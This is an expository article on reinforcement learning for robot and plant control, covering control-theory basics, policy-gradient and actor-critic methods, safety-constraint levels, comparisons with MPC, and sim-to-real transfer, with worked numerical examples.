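# Reinforcement learning for controlling robots and other physical systems: how policies are learned from data and how their safety is assured

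## Physical plants, feedback control and learned policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves a rule for choosing actions by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Engineers use it to produce controllers for legged robots, drones, fusion devices and chemical plants. The resulting controller is usually a neural network, a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and no engineer writes its control law by hand. Control theory, the older discipline, derives such laws from equations and provides the vocabulary for stating what a machine should do and must never do.

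The machines are cyber-physical systems, meaning that a physical process and the computers that sense and steer it are treated as one system. The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also includes time in its definition, under which such systems fulfil "time-sensitive functions". A spreadsheet gives the same answer if it takes an extra tenth of a second, but a brake command that arrives that late has a different effect because the vehicle has moved in the meantime.

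### The feedback loop

The plant is the physical system being controlled, such as a robot arm, a plasma or a distillation column. A sensor measures the plant, and a program called the controller turns the measurement into a command. An actuator (a motor, a valve, a magnet coil) turns the command into force, flow or current. The plant responds, and the sensor measures it again. A control textbook from Pearson calls this closed-loop or feedback control, as opposed to open-loop control, where the command is computed without measuring the output. A thermostat is closed-loop, while a toaster on a timer is open-loop.

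Feedback corrects for disturbances that nobody predicted. But a controller that reacts strongly to slightly outdated measurements can push the plant the wrong way, and the error then grows from one cycle to the next.

A digital controller reads its sensors at a fixed interval, the sampling time, and usually holds each command constant until the next reading. The sensor, network, computation and actuator add further delay. As *Industrial Applications of PID Control* (2011) explains, no controller can counter an unmeasured disturbance before the loop's dead time, its total delay, has passed. The error that builds up until then depends on the size of the disturbance, how fast the plant responds and the length of the delay, not on the control law. Actuators also have limits. A motor, for example, cannot exceed its maximum torque, however large the command.

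A cart on a straight track will serve as the running example. It has position $p$ (in metres) and speed $v$, and the controller sets an acceleration $u$ between −2 and 2 m/s², updated every 0.1 s. A wall stands at $p = 10$ m. With the command held constant between updates, the motion is

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + 0.1\,v_k + 0.005\,u_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + 0.1\,u_k.$$

From 4 m/s, full braking takes 2 s and 4 m. Every 0.1 s of delay before the brakes respond adds another 0.4 m.

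### One problem in two notations

Control engineers write any plant of this kind as

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(x_k).$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the command, $w_k$ a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and $\pi$ the policy, also called the controller. For the cart, $x = (p, v)$. The engineer chooses a cost $l_k(x_k, u_k)$ for each step and looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

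Reinforcement learning starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The states and actions are the same $x$ and $u$. The transition probability $P(x_{k+1} \mid x_k, u_k)$ is the distribution of $f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$ when $w_k$ is random. If the cart is at 2 m, moving at 1 m/s with $u = 0$, the equations put it at 2.1 m one step later; with random gusts, $P$ is a small cloud of states around that point. For the objective, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, set $l_k = -\gamma^k r(x_k, u_k)$, which gives

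$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k l_k(x_k,u_k)\Big] \;=\; -\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k r(x_k,u_k)\Big].$$

The sum on the right is the return. The same policy minimises the cost and maximises the return, and Schoellig, Müller and colleagues call the two formulations equivalent in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026).

The equivalence depends on $x$ containing everything about the past that matters for the future. If the cart's commands arrive one step late, its next position and speed also depend on the command already sent, so the state has to become $(p_k, v_k, u_{k-1})$. According to Schoellig and colleagues, practitioners commonly feed a policy all the measurements they have, sometimes with some history, without knowing whether these make up the full state.

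The plain MDP also has no separate element for constraints such as avoiding the wall. A designer can lower the reward for hitting it, but imposing a hard limit requires extending the formalism.

Control theory and reinforcement learning differ more in their assumptions than in the problem they address. Control theory has traditionally taken a model of $f$ as given and offered guarantees under known operating conditions. Reinforcement learning makes few assumptions about $f$ and learns from samples of it. According to Brunke and colleagues, this makes it adaptable but sacrifices formal guarantees.

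### Stability, constraints and robustness

Stability concerns an equilibrium $\bar{x}$, a state in which the plant would rest under the policy. The equilibrium is stable if a plant that starts close to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if the distance also shrinks to zero:

$$\lVert x_k - \bar{x} \rVert \le \beta(\lVert x_0 - \bar{x} \rVert, k),$$

where $\beta$ grows with the starting distance and falls to zero as $k$ increases. In general the property is local. It holds for starting points within some radius of $\bar{x}$, and outside that radius the definition promises nothing.

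Constraint satisfaction means that $g(x_k, u_k) \le 0$ at every step, where the function $g$ encodes the limits. For the cart, these are $p - 10 \le 0$ and $|u| - 2 \le 0$. A plant can meet its limits now and still be unable to meet them later. For example, a cart at 9 m moving at 4 m/s is within its limits, but it needs 4 m to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the controller does. Engineers therefore work with a safe set, which consists of states inside the limits from which some permitted action always keeps the plant inside the set.

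Robustness means that one of these properties holds for every disturbance and model error in a stated range. For example, if worn brakes decelerate the cart at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², its stopping distance from 4 m/s rises from 4 m to 5.3 m, and a controller that was safe for the nominal cart may no longer be safe. Under a persistent disturbance, the plant usually doesn't converge exactly to the equilibrium $\bar{x}$. Input-to-state stability, the common robust version of stability, therefore adds a second term to the bound above that grows with the largest disturbance, so the plant only has to end up near the equilibrium.

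### Three standard controllers

PID control computes the command from the error $e$, the difference between target and measurement, as a weighted sum of the present error (proportional), its accumulated past (integral) and its rate of change (derivative). The integral term removes lasting offsets, and the derivative term anticipates future error. PID control needs no model of the plant, but someone has to choose the three weights, called gains. According to GlobalSpec's *PID Controllers, 2nd Edition*, it is sufficient for many problems, particularly when the process is benign and the requirements are modest. A 2002 Honeywell survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and pulp and paper found that 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID, according to lecture notes from UniSA, or 98%, according to slides from LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund. However, Åström and Hägglund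 (2019) see ample evidence that many manually tuned PID controllers work badly.

The cart shows how much the gains matter. Suppose it starts at rest at 0 m with a target of 9 m, and the controller uses only the proportional and derivative terms. The law $u = (9 - p) - 2v$, cut off at ±2, brings the cart up to 9 m without ever passing it. The law $u = 4(9 - p) - v$ also makes the target asymptotically stable, but even with an unlimited motor the cart would swing out to about 13.7 m before settling. With the real motor limits, after 2.7 s the cart is at 7.29 m, moving at 5.4 m/s, and the controller is still accelerating it. The cart needs another 7.29 m to stop, but only 2.71 m remain before the position limit at 10 m. A proof that a controller is stable is therefore not evidence that it satisfies the constraints.

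The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) replaces hand-picked gains with computed ones. The engineer describes the plant by a linear model $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$, with $x$ measured from the target, and sets a price on deviation and effort through the cost $\sum_k (x_k^\top Q x_k + u_k^\top R u_k)$. The best policy is then $u = -Kx$, where

$$K = (R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A, \qquad P = Q + A^\top P A - A^\top P B K.$$

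A computer solves these equations once, before the machine runs. If the cart's cost is the squared position error plus the squared command, the gains approach 1 on position and $\sqrt{2}$ on speed as the sampling rate increases. The method requires $A$ and $B$, but they need not be exact. Schoellig and colleagues cite results in which a regulator computed from estimated matrices still stabilises the plant with a bounded loss of performance, and they point to robust variants for larger errors. The calculation does not account for the wall or the ±2 limit.

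Model predictive control (MPC) includes the limits as constraints in an optimization problem. At every step, a program searches for the sequence of commands over the next $H$ steps that minimizes a predicted objective while satisfying the constraints. It applies the first command, then solves the problem again from the next measurement. MPC requires a model of the plant, the constraints, and enough computing power to finish within the sampling time.

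The horizon can also be too short. Suppose MPC looks 1 s ahead and the cart is at 4 m, moving at 5 m/s. Full braking brings it to 8 m at 3 m/s, so a plan exists that keeps the cart short of the wall at all ten predicted steps. But the cart then needs 2.25 m to stop and has only 2 m. The usual remedy is to require that the last predicted state lie in a terminal set, where a known simple controller can safely take over. Robust versions also tighten the constraints to leave room for a bounded model error. Brunke and colleagues note that planning for the worst case usually yields poor performance.

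### Why engineers turn to learning

The equations for a walking robot do not fit on one line as the cart's do, in large part because of contact. When a foot meets the floor, the force on it jumps from zero to a large value almost at once, and a linear model fitted on one side of that jump is of little use on the other. Friction causes a similar problem. A joint sticks until the torque passes a threshold, then slips, and the threshold changes with wear and temperature.

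Dynamic programming, the textbook method for solving an MDP, becomes infeasible in high dimensions when it tabulates the value of every state. At 100 grid points per variable, the cart, with two state variables, needs 10,000 entries, and a drone with twelve needs $10^{24}$.

Some plants have no adequate model. Even with a good model, MPC may be too slow because it must solve a new optimisation problem at every step. One solution is to run MPC offline on many states and train a neural network to copy its commands. Schoellig and colleagues give speed and a constant running time as the main reasons for doing this.

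Reinforcement learning gets around several of these obstacles because it needs only samples of $f$, from a simulator or the machine itself, and model-free versions never build a model of $f$. Schoellig and colleagues cite four-legged walking and autonomous drone racing among its successes. In their comparison of methods, model-free reinforcement learning requires little prior knowledge but a great deal of data, and its entry for closed-loop guarantees is "none intrinsic". *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), a paper on safe sets for robots, also warns that learning-based controllers in general can behave unsafely during both training and deployment.

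Learning can also tune the gains of a PID controller or an LQR instead of the weights of a neural network. In one pole-balancing example, Schoellig and colleagues tune a single gain by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results of earlier trials and uses it to pick the next one. They reached a near-optimal value in five iterations, with 30 seconds of data per trial. Where a fixed structure is good enough, this approach needs much less data, and the controller keeps whatever properties the structure has. The case for a neural policy is strongest where no such structure is good enough. Researchers disagree about how often that happens, and Schoellig and colleagues want benchmarks that compare data needs, prior knowledge, robustness and safety alongside task performance.

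### Three strengths of safety claim

"Safe" can mean different things in this literature. Brunke and colleagues sort safety claims into three levels, using a constraint function $c$ that is positive when the plant breaks a limit. For the wall, $c = p - 10$.

| Level | Claim | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Constraints encouraged | $c \le \varepsilon$, with a penalty on $\varepsilon \ge 0$ in the cost; or $\mathbb{E}[\sum_k c] \le d$ |
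| II | Constraints satisfied with a stated probability | $\Pr(c \le 0) \ge q$ at each step |
| III | Constraints satisfied always | $c \le 0$ at every step |

Level I includes both penalties and limits on an expected total. A penalty discourages violations but does not by itself limit how often they happen. A limit $d$ on the expected total does, though only on average. If a run counts as 1 when the cart hits the wall and 0 otherwise, $d = 0.01$ permits an average of one crash per hundred runs.

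At Level II, the probability applies to each step, and a 10-second run of the cart has 100 steps. With $q = 0.99$ and independent violations, the chance of a run with no violation is $0.99^{100}$, about 37%. If violations are not independent, the per-step figure alone guarantees nothing about the whole run, because a 1% risk at each of 100 steps can add up to a 100% chance of a violation. A Level II claim is informative only if it is clear whether the probability is per step or per run.

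A Level III guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. For example, a proof that the cart never reaches the wall may assume that the brakes can slow it at 2 m/s². If they can only manage 1.5 m/s², the cart can hit the wall even though the proof is valid.

One machine can combine levels, with a hard limit on motor torque and a soft limit on speed. Brunke and colleagues place reinforcement learning that only discourages dangerous actions at Level I. Methods that start from a model of the plant, or that add a certificate or a backup controller to a learned policy, typically reach Level II or III.

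The appropriate level depends on how much harm a violation would do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as vehicle collisions, attitude limits in aerospace and voltage limits in power systems. Hard constraints require an accurate model and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour. Soft constraints suit exploration in a simulator, where a crash does no physical damage. The review recommends combining the two, with soft penalties during training and a hard filter on the policy's actions once it is deployed.

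## How reinforcement learning computes a control policy

A neural policy $\pi_\theta$ has many adjustable numbers $\theta$, called weights, and training searches for weights that give a high return. If the training program had smooth equations for the plant, it could differentiate the return with respect to each weight and adjust the weights slightly to increase it. Often the equations are unavailable or contain jumps, such as the sudden change in force when a robot's foot meets the floor. Policy gradient methods estimate the same derivatives from trials.

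### The policy gradient

The method needs a random policy. For each state, $\pi_\theta(u \mid x)$ is a probability distribution over commands, and the program draws a command from it. One run of the plant produces a trajectory $\tau = (x_0, u_0, x_1, u_1, \dots)$ with return $R(\tau)$. The probability of that trajectory is

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(x_0)\prod_k \pi_\theta(u_k \mid x_k)\,P(x_{k+1} \mid x_k, u_k).$$

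The expected return is the integral of $p_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)$ over all trajectories, and the weights enter it only through $p_\theta$. Since $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The terms $\log p(x_0)$ and $\log P(x_{k+1} \mid x_k, u_k)$ do not contain $\theta$, so their derivatives are zero, and the plant's equations drop out:

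$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_k \mid x_k)\Big].$$

The score, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u \mid x)$, gives a direction of change in $\theta$ that makes the command $u$ more likely in state $x$. The plant determines which states and rewards a trial produces, so the program has to run the plant, but it does not need $f$.

A simpler plant than the cart is $x^+ = x + u$, where $x^+$ is the next state. The policy draws $u$ from a normal distribution with mean $-kx$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain $k$ is its only weight. The cost is $(x^+)^2$ after a single step. For $x = 1$, an engineer who knows the plant can write down the expected cost, $(1-k)^2 + \sigma^2$, and its derivative with respect to $k$, $-2(1-k)$, which is $-1.6$ at $k = 0.2$.

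A program without a model of the plant uses the score, which here is $-(u + k)/\sigma^2$. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and the program draws two commands, one a standard deviation above the mean of −0.2 and the other a standard deviation below it.

| Command | Next state | Cost | Score | Cost × score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.69 | −2 | −3.38 |
| −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 |

The last column averages −1.6, the same value the formula gives. Because the goal is to reduce the cost, the program steps against the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, $k$ moves from 0.2 to 0.36, and the expected cost falls from 0.89 to 0.66.

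These two draws are convenient. In general, the estimate from a single draw has a standard deviation of about 3.8 around the true −1.6, so it takes about 560 draws to get an average with a standard error of 10%. The second row shows part of the problem. The command −0.7 was good, yet on its own it would push $k$ slightly down, because every cost is positive and so every sample pushes the policy away from its own command.

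The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average cost of 0.89, from each cost. The two rows then give $(1.69 - 0.89)\times(-2) = -1.6$ and $(0.09 - 0.89)\times 2 = -1.6$. The expected gradient stays the same because the score averages to zero over the draws. The number of draws needed for the same precision falls to about 300. In longer runs, programs also weight each score only by the rewards that come after the command, because a command cannot affect earlier rewards.

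The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992, repeatedly runs the policy, estimates the gradient and updates the policy. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to a plant with four state variables and gives one point of reward for every time step on which two of them stay within ±0.2. Running such an experiment tens of thousands of times on hardware can be too expensive, so most training takes place in a simulator.

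### Action values and Q-learning

Another family of methods learns how good each command is. The action-value function $Q_\pi(x, u)$ is the expected return when the controller applies $u$ in state $x$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on. A controller that has the $Q$ of the best policy only needs to apply the command with the highest value in the current state.

Q-learning estimates that function from single transitions. After the plant moves from $x$ to $x^+$ under $u$ and yields the reward $r$, the program updates

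$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow Q(x,u) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(x^+,u') - Q(x,u)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the old estimate is −5, the reward is −1, the best value at the next state is −3 and $\gamma = 0.9$. The new evidence points to $-1 + 0.9 \times (-3) = -3.7$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate moves from −5 to −4.87. This update contains no plant equations either.

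The hard part is finding the maximum over $u'$, which the program has to do at every update and again whenever it picks a command. This is easy when there are only a few possible commands. The deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version that learned to play Atari games, chose among 4 to 18 actions depending on the game. When Schoellig and colleagues use DQN to swing up and balance a pole on a cart, they allow three actions: a fixed push left, a fixed push right, and no push.

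Most machines need finer commands and more of them. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone with four rotors, each on a rotating joint, which together take eight commands. With ten levels for each command, there are 100 million combinations to compare.

### Actor-critic methods

Actor-critic methods train a policy, called the actor, together with a critic that estimates values. Both are usually neural networks. The critic's estimates supply a state-dependent baseline. If $V(x)$ is the policy's average return from state $x$, the advantage $A(x,u) = Q(x,u) - V(x)$ measures how much better command $u$ is than the policy's average in that state. Schoellig and colleagues count actor-critic methods among the model-free methods most suitable for control, and say that the critic usually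 makes training more stable and efficient than a pure policy gradient.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) addresses a problem of stale data. Trials are expensive, so the program takes many small gradient steps on one batch, but the batch came from the old policy and describes the new one less and less well. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho = \pi_{\text{new}}(u \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(u \mid x)$ for each command in the batch and maximises the average of

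$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

The clip replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. Once a good command has become $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely, making it more likely does not increase the objective further.

In the one-gain example, the command −0.7 has an advantage of 0.8 and the command 0.3 has an advantage of −0.8. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, small steps on these two samples raise $k$ to about 0.30. The better command is then 1.2 times as likely as before and the worse one 0.8 times as likely. Both gradients vanish there, so $k$ stops short of 0.36 until new trials arrive. The clip only removes the gradient that would push $k$ further, so a large step can still overshoot the range.

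PPO still needs a lot of data. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) used it to train a drone policy for 200 million steps, simulating 4,096 drones at once. Training took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A single real drone would need 46 days to carry out 200 million commands at the controller's rate of 50 per second.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses old data more freely. The program stores past transitions, trains the critic on them with an update like that of Q-learning, and trains the actor to favour commands that the critic rates highly. The actor thus takes over the search for the maximum, and continuous commands pose no special problem. SAC also changes the objective by adding an entropy term:

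$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k\big(r(x_k,u_k) + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid x_k))\big)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{H} = -\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(u \mid x)].$$

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's commands are, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours that spread. Suppose the one-gain program could also adjust $\sigma$. The expected cost $(1-k)^2 + \sigma^2$ is lowest at $\sigma = 0$, so training on this cost alone would shrink the randomness, and with it the variety of commands from which the program learns. The entropy of a normal distribution is $\log \sigma$ plus a constant, so with the entropy term, the program chooses $\sigma$ to minimise $\sigma^2 - \beta \log \sigma$. This is smallest at $\sigma = \sqrt{\beta/2}$, or 0.5 when $\beta = 0.5$, so the policy keeps exploring. After training, engineers usually apply the mean command and drop the randomness.

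Only the actor runs on the machine, so the critic can use inputs that exist only in the simulator. Zhang and colleagues give their actor 33 numbers, which cover velocities, current and target pose, joint angles and the previous command. Their critic receives those and eight more, the exact thrust and reaction torque of each rotor. This extra information can help a privileged critic, as it is called, estimate the value of states more accurately. Used as a baseline, the critic doesn't bias the policy gradient, because the score averages to zero whatever state information the critic receives. But the actor still receives only its 33 numbers, so it can't distinguish two situations that produce the same numbers, even if they call for different commands.

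### Learning a model of the plant

Model-based reinforcement learning fits a model $\hat{P}(x_{k+1} \mid x_k, u_k)$ to recorded transitions and typically needs fewer samples than model-free learning. The model has two main uses. Dyna-style methods generate artificial transitions with it and train the policy on those alongside the real ones. Decision-time planning uses the model to plan at every control step. Schoellig and colleagues treat this as MPC with a learned dynamics model $f$.

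Both uses inherit the model's errors, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that an optimiser may favour actions that exploit them. Suppose a learned model of the cart puts its maximum braking deceleration at 2.2 m/s², when the true value is 2 m/s². A planner rewarded for arriving early brakes from 4 m/s as late as the model allows, 3.64 m before the wall. The real cart needs 4 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 1.2 m/s. Many methods therefore train an ensemble of models and use the disagreement between their predictions to measure uncertainty.

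A more accurate model doesn't necessarily give a better controller, either. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) call the boundary between the two approaches blurry. Ibex-RL, the learned heating controller they tested, combines them by solving an MPC problem at each step and adjusting both the thermal model and the weights of the cost function by gradient descent. Earlier work they cite found that fitting the model only for prediction gave smaller prediction errors but worse control than fitting it both to predict and to reproduce a good controller's commands.

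Planning at every step is slower than running a trained policy, but it lets the controller adopt a new goal or revised limit at the next step. A trained policy can only respond to changes that its inputs and training cover.

### Tuning a few gains instead

Kunapuli and colleagues' policy has three layers of 256 units, with more than 130,000 weights in the connections between those layers alone. Many controllers have fewer than ten adjustable numbers, and Bayesian optimisation works better for those. It treats the performance of the whole closed loop as an unknown function $J(\theta)$ of these numbers, and each experiment gives one value of $J$. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, predicts $J$ for every untested setting and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An acquisition function weighs the two to pick the next experiment.

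Schoellig and colleagues tuned a single pole-balancing gain on an easy plant, measuring $J$ as the average of tracking error and control effort. The whole search used about two and a half minutes of data. They say controller tuning usually involves a few to several tens of parameters. Tuning many more requires specialised variants of the method.

The known structure also lets an engineer restrict the search. In the plant $x^+ = x + u$ with $u = -kx$, the state shrinks at every step for any $k$ between 0 and 2. If the search is confined to that interval, every trial is stable. Finding the interval takes some knowledge of the plant, and nobody can write down a comparable range for 130,000 network weights.

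### Why the result carries no guarantee

Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning. They are more optimistic about model-based methods, because a model lets engineers add Lyapunov functions, barrier functions or safety filters. These additions, rather than the learning updates, provide the guarantee.

The objective is the average reward over many runs. Suppose a faster approach to the wall earns the cart 0.5 more on every run, but one run in a thousand ends in a crash with a reward of −100. Crashes lower the average reward by only 0.1, so training that works perfectly will produce a policy that takes the faster approach. A larger penalty would reverse this choice, but training would still favor speed whenever the added reward exceeded the average loss from crashes.

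The critic is an approximation fitted to the states and commands encountered in training. Where data are thin, its values can be badly wrong. Because the actor moves towards commands the critic rates highly, it also moves towards those the critic overrates.

Training is also noisy. In the DQN example, the program sometimes tries a random action to discover better ones, and Schoellig and colleagues report that performance can temporarily deteriorate during training. Stopping at a different time or starting from a different random seed produces a different controller.

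The update includes no check for stability. With a step size of 1.5 instead of 0.1, the same correct gradient of −1.6 would have changed $k$ from 0.2 to 2.6. The plant would then follow $x^+ = -1.6x$ on average, overshooting by more at every step.

Smaller steps do not guarantee stability, because the best policy for a discounted objective can itself be unstable. Consider the plant $x^+ = 1.1x + u$, which drifts away from zero without control, with a cost of $0.01x^2 + u^2$ per step and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.8$. The optimal policy is $u \approx -0.08x$, which gives $x^+ \approx 1.02x$. The deviation doubles every 35 steps because discounting gives later deviations too little weight to justify more control effort. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the optimal policy gives $x^+ \approx 0.88x$, which is stable. Practitioners use discount factors close to 1, which makes this failure less likely,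 but only an analysis of the resulting loop can show whether it is stable.

### Comparisons with MPC and other tuned controllers

Without a guarantee, the case for a learned policy rests on measured performance, and many published comparisons gave the learned controller an unfair advantage. Kunapuli and colleagues surveyed work on drones that follow a moving target and found that researchers had compared trained policies with conventional controllers that were tuned by hand, tuned for hovering, or not given information about the upcoming path.

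They then ran the comparison in simulation with these differences removed. The conventional controller was a geometric controller, which uses the drone's equations to turn position error into a desired acceleration, then an orientation, then thrust and torque. Bayesian optimisation tuned its eight gains on the same reward and flight paths that PPO used, and both controllers received the next ten target points. Over 1,000 flights, the learned policy had a root-mean-square position error of 0.119 m, against 0.158 m for the geometric controller. Most of that advantage came from the first moments after a large disturbance. Later, the geometric controller's error went to zero, while the policy kept a small offset. Both controllers had been optimised for the same reward, out of 15. The policy's average was higher on the plain drone (14.2 against 13.4), and the geometric controller's was slightly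 higher on a drone with an arm (13.8 against 13.6).

A ball-catching test in the same study shows when the quick start matters. The figures are for a policy with the same centre-of-mass measurements as the geometric controller.

| Time available for the catch | Learned policy | Geometric controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.79 s | 72% | 30% |
| 1.09 s | 75% | 37% |
| 1.53 s | 85% | 49% |
| 1.99 s | 94% | 97% |

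The policy depended much more on an accurate simulator than the geometric controller did. Kunapuli and colleagues optimised both controllers without modelling motor lag and thrust limits, then tested them with those effects present. The policy's position error was 0.856 m and the geometric controller's was 0.234 m. When the effects were also modelled during optimisation, the errors were 0.164 m and 0.183 m respectively.

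Zhang and colleagues compared a learned policy with nonlinear MPC on a real tilt-rotor drone. Both ran on the same platform and software, and the MPC's model included the servo motors that tilt the rotors. The policy was trained in a simulator that included measured actuator behaviour and delays. MPC held position more accurately once the drone had settled. The policy moved between poses faster, its orientation error varied less across the tests, and it needed less onboard computation. These results resemble those of the simulated study, which used a different conventional controller.

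An MPC baseline can also lose for reasons that have little to do with MPC itself. Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, tested only conventional controllers, in simulation. When each method got the same number of tuning attempts, one moved from last place to first in average error, though its lead on fresh tests depended on a wider search range for one gain. They also replayed measured computing delays against a 20-millisecond deadline. Late commands ended the flight in three of four MPC configurations with delays from a desktop computer, and in all four with delays from a Raspberry Pi 5, a small low-cost board. Capping the solver at 100 iterations removed every missed deadline. If a learned policy beats an MPC without such a cap, the solver settings may be the reason.

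Outside robotics, Mulayim and colleagues ran MPC and a reinforcement learning controller, Ibex-RL, for about a month each on the heat pump of an occupied house in Indiana. Both used the same type of thermal model, about a month of training data, and hourly decisions with a 24-hour horizon. After adjusting for weather, MPC used 18.1% less energy than a constant setpoint, and Ibex-RL used 20.9% less. The 95% intervals, 4.4 to 30.9% for MPC and 2.6 to 38.3% for Ibex-RL, were far wider than the difference between the two controllers.

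Part of the learning controller's saving came from keeping the house colder, at an average of 18.3 °C against 19.1 °C. After correction for indoor temperature, MPC instead saved more than the learning controller, 11.3% against 8.0%, though the difference was again not significant. The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learning controller, once on its second day, when it was still adjusting its cost weights. By the end, its estimate of solar heating had drifted below zero, which would mean that sunshine cooled the house.

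The conditions were not quite equal, because the two trials took place in different winters, MPC recalculated its penalty for discomfort every 12 hours while the learning controller's stayed fixed, and MPC's training data had more temperature variation. Learning's clearest advantage was in labour. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that a new house would need about two days of control work with Ibex-RL and five with MPC, plus four days of installation for either.

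## Training in simulation and moving the policy to the machine

After training a policy in a simulator, engineers usually copy the network to the robot and run it without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in the simulator and on the machine.

### The pipeline

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues used a now-standard pipeline to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles.

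Training in simulation starts with a rigid-body simulator, which represents the robot as a set of links with masses and joints. At each time step, the simulator finds which links touch the ground, computes the contact forces and moves the links accordingly. Rudin and colleagues used steps of 5 milliseconds, and the policy issued a new command every fourth step, or 50 times a second. To save computing time, they checked for contact only at the feet, shanks, knees and body.

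Simulating many copies of a robot in parallel shortens training. In one case, a single graphics processor simulated 4,096 robots at once. Each robot took 24 policy steps, the program updated the policy with PPO on the resulting 98,304 transitions, and the cycle repeated 1,500 times. One robot would need to walk for 34 days to collect the total of about 147 million transitions. The whole run produced a policy for rough terrain in less than 20 minutes, whereas earlier learned controllers for such terrain had taken between 12 and 120 hours. A policy for flat ground took less than four minutes.

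Adding more simulated robots eventually stops helping. If the batch size stays fixed, more robots means fewer consecutive steps from each. Learning suffered when each robot contributed fewer than about 25 steps (half a second), because the advantage estimates need rewards from a stretch of consecutive steps.

The robots began on easy terrain. A robot that walked off its 8-metre tile started the next run on a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the commanded distance moved back a level. The height of each stair step increased from 5 to 20 cm across the levels. The program also varied the friction coefficient from robot to robot, between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the sensor readings, and shoved each robot every 10 seconds, changing its speed by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction.

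The exported network takes in velocities, joint angles, its previous output and 108 terrain heights around the robot. It outputs target joint positions, which a simple controller at each joint converts into torque. On the real ANYmal, Rudin and colleagues sent these targets straight to the motors, without filtering them or checking them against constraints.

In simulation, the policy climbed 20 cm steps almost every time at a commanded 0.75 m/s. The real robot had to build its terrain map from laser scans, and errors in the map made walking less robust, mainly at higher speeds. Rudin and colleagues therefore capped the commanded speed at 0.6 m/s. The robot then walked up and down stairs, but they do not report how often it succeeded.

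### Where the simulator and the machine differ

The faulty terrain map is one of several sources of the gap, and they call for different remedies.

| Source | Example | Usual remedies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contact and friction | A foot slips on wet tiles | Random friction and varied terrain in training |
| Actuator dynamics | Torque lags behind the command | System identification, or a learned actuator model |
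| Delay | A command responds to an old measurement | Realistic delays in the simulator; past observations as policy inputs |
| Sensor and estimation errors | The position estimate drifts | Noise in training; error models fitted to real data |
| Wear and other changes | A knock shifts the camera | Random parameters in training; recalibration from new data |

System identification means estimating a simulator's parameters from recordings of the machine. It works well for quantities that stay fixed and clearly affect the recorded data. It's less useful for friction, which changes with the floor.

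ANYmal's actuators were hard to model because a command to any of the 12 joints passes through communication delays, control software, a motor, gears and a spring before it becomes torque. An earlier analytical model had nearly a hundred parameters. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, replaced it with a small neural network. To train it, they moved the robot's feet along sine waves of varying size and frequency, disturbed the robot by hand, and recorded position errors, speeds and torques 400 times a second. Because the 12 actuators are identical, less than four minutes of recording gave more than a million samples.

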